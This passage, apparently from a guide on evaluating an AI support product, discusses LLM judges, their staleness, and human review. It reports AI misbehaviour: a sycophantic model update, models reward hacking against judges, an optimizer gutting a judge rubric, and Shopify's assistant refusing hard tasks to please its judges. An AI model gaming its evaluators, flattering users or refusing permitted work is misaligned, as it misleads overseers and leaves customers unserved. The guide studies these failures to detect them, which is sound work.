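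OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. However, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no evaluation for it.

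OpenAI released the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on them, however many users took part.

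Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

The remarks from OpenAI's testers justified a few days of targeted testing, which would have been much less disruptive than a public reversal. But a single case can't show that expert unease should always stop a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers disliked models that turned out fine, and people who know a product well may dislike any change to it.

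### How a judge goes stale

A judge that matched people in January may not match them in June, even if nobody has touched its prompt. The support company can separate the main causes with a few cheap tests:

| Possible cause | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changed or replaced the judge's model | Run the judge again on the 200 drafts that people have already labelled | $2 |
| The reviewers' standards changed | Have a reviewer regrade 30 old drafts without seeing the old verdicts | $150 |
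| New customers, new topics or a new product model changed the drafts | Label 200 fresh random drafts and compare the judge's error rates with the old ones | $1,000 |
| Developers tuned the product to the judge | Grade 2,000 drafts from old and new versions with a different judge | About $20 per version |

The fresh labels are the most important test because they reveal a problem whatever its cause, but they detect only large changes. If half of the 200 drafts are bad, the company has about an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.50, but it would usually miss a fall to 0.60.

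The company shouldn't wait for the next major release to relabel if it sees any of these signs:

- The judge's score rises, but repeat messages, complaints and staff edits don't fall.
- The share of "unknown" verdicts jumps, or two judges start to disagree more often.
- Reviewers who read transcripts keep overruling the judge in the same direction.
- The company changes a policy that the judge's prompt mentions, or starts serving a new group of customers.
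- Either the product or the judge moves to a new model.

The test messages also become less useful over time. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. If every version passes a test, the company should make it harder.

### Tuning a product until it pleases the judge

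Staleness is most awkward when using the judge causes it. The company's judge passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. If developers always keep the version with the highest score, they may gradually find a style that makes the judge pass more bad drafts. In the worst case, it would pass all of them, and the share of drafts it passes would rise from 60% to 95% even though half were still bad.

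Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this divergence with human ratings as the reference. They had GPT-3.5 act as both judge and author for 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. After five rounds of rewriting, 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

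The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only quality for which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human ratings also rose in the later rounds.

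When a copy of the GPT-3.5 judge scored each essay on its own, without the history of feedback and revisions, its scores were close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge had different amounts of that history. So part of the remedy is to have the judge score each draft without the history. These models were weak by current standards, and the study covers one kind of writing.

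Training a model on a judge's scores optimizes for those scores much more strongly than a few rewrites do. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a model to score well against rubrics for medical consultations, and its scores rose. Judges given no rubric then compared its answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two out of three pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all of them. One answer from the trained model mentioned the need for emergency care only after two thousand characters. People might have judged the pairs differently, but the result is hard to reconcile with a real improvement.

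Shopify had the same problem when it trained its assistant on its judges' scores. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. Shopify had to update both its judges and its code checks to recognise such behaviour.

A second judge can give early warning that a model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a model's answers at regular intervals during training, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, the model is probably learning to do this, since a fixed bias in the training judge would only shift all of its own scores up or down. For the same purpose, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different developers and counts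 a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. The panel members matched human graders about as well as people match each other in similar studies, but the panel would miss any fault its members share.

The support company can copy this by keeping one judge and 500 messages that developers never use for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses a similar alarm, which goes off when the score on the tuning cases rises but the score on the reserved cases does not. Its test sets have only 9 to 100 cases, so a single alarm could easily be due to chance. Even with 500 messages, the company should look for a gap that persists over several versions.

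Wahi also describes how an automated search can exploit faults in the software around a judge. An AI optimizer was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

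To fix this, Wahi lets code checks overrule the judge, but not the reverse. He also plants test cases that a system can't pass without access to the answers. For example, the company could store a message about an order that doesn't exist and record an arbitrary number as the answer. If a draft contains that number, the system must have had access to the answers.

### How often people still need to look

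Anthropic's guide says human review need only be occasional once the automated graders are robust. *AI Evals* recommends much more human review, with at least 100 fresh transcripts every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 in the weeks between. For mature products with stable use, it reduces this to monthly analysis. Eugene Yan argues in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* that automated evaluators can't make up for a team that has stopped reading outputs and customer feedback.

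Much of the disagreement is resolved by separating two reasons for reading transcripts, which are to check a judge's verdicts and to find new faults. Anthropic's remark is about checking verdicts, and elsewhere in the same guide the company recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. Once a judge has passed its tests, people don't need to relabel transcripts weekly to check it unless something changes. But testing a judge doesn't add missing faults to its rubric, so people have to keep reading transcripts to find them.

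In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng worries about the opposite mistake. He writes that many teams rely on human evaluation for too long because they see automated evaluation as a huge investment. He suggests starting with as few as five examples and gradually shifting the work away from people. Teams can do this and keep up weekly reading, as long as they don't take all the hours that automation saves out of the reading.

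Reading transcripts frequently mainly helps the company find faults sooner. Suppose a new fault affects 5% of the company's drafts, or 50 a day. Someone who reads 20 random transcripts a week has a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week, by which time it has affected at most 350 customers. Over a 13-week quarter, the reader covers 260 transcripts for $1,300. Reading all 260 at the end of the quarter costs the same and would almost certainly find the fault, but up to 4,550 customers could have received a faulty draft by then. If a fault affects only 1% of drafts, the weekly reader has an 18% chance of seeing it in a given week, so the company also needs customer complaints and automated flags to help catch rare faults.

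### When human and automated results conflict

The company should decide before a release which result wins, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to trust the one they like. It could use this rule:

1. **A code check and a person disagree about a fact.** Look at the records. If the check is right, fix the product, and if it is wrong, fix the check and run it again on both versions.
2. **The judge favors the new version and reviewers don't.** Follow the reviewers if they graded random drafts without knowing the version, and if their margin of error rules out the improvement that the judge's score implies. If the margin is too wide to tell, collect more labels.
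3. **Reviewers favor the new version and the judge doesn't.** Read the drafts behind the judge's fall. If they contain a serious fault that reviewers missed, hold the release. Otherwise, release it and repair the judge.
4. **Experts are uneasy but have no numbers.** Postpone the release and turn the unease into a question that reviewers can answer.
5. **Customers like the new version in a live experiment, but reviewers or the judge find a serious fault.** Hold it until the fault is fixed.
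6. **The conflict is still open at the deadline.** Keep the old version. If the possible harm is small and reversible, the company can instead give the new one to 1% of customers, with an automatic return to the old version.

The more courteous version from earlier sections looks like a 10-point improvement when the company corrects the scores with the judge's old error rates. In the human study, reviewers grade both versions' drafts for 200 messages. The two drafts get different verdicts for 40 messages, with 18 favoring the new version and 22 the old one. That is a fall of 2 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true change is probably between −8 and +4. Ten points is well outside this range, so the company should hold the release and conclude that the judge is rewarding courtesy. If the 40 pairs had split 26 to 14 in favor of the new version, the estimate would have been +6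 points with a similar margin. That would have been compatible with the judge's result, and the release could have gone ahead.

If its most experienced staff are uneasy about the new version, the company could ask them to mark what bothers them in ten drafts. They might notice that the new version agrees with customers who are wrong about the policy. Reviewers could then check 100 drafts from each version for that problem, at a cost of $1,000. That sample is large enough to detect a rise from 5% of drafts to 20%, and two reviewers could check it in about a week.

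Ng's rule is that if a skilled human judge finds one version significantly better and the automated evaluation doesn't, the evaluation is wrong. This works for questions of taste, but it gives human judgment too much weight on questions of fact. Reviewers miss errors in confidently written text, and a customer who is wrongly told that a refund has gone through has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

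The Fin team has standing rules against knowingly releasing a version that resolves fewer conversations or makes more false claims. It has also held back changes that clearly won their live experiments, because judges found that the agent was handing customers over to human staff less smoothly.
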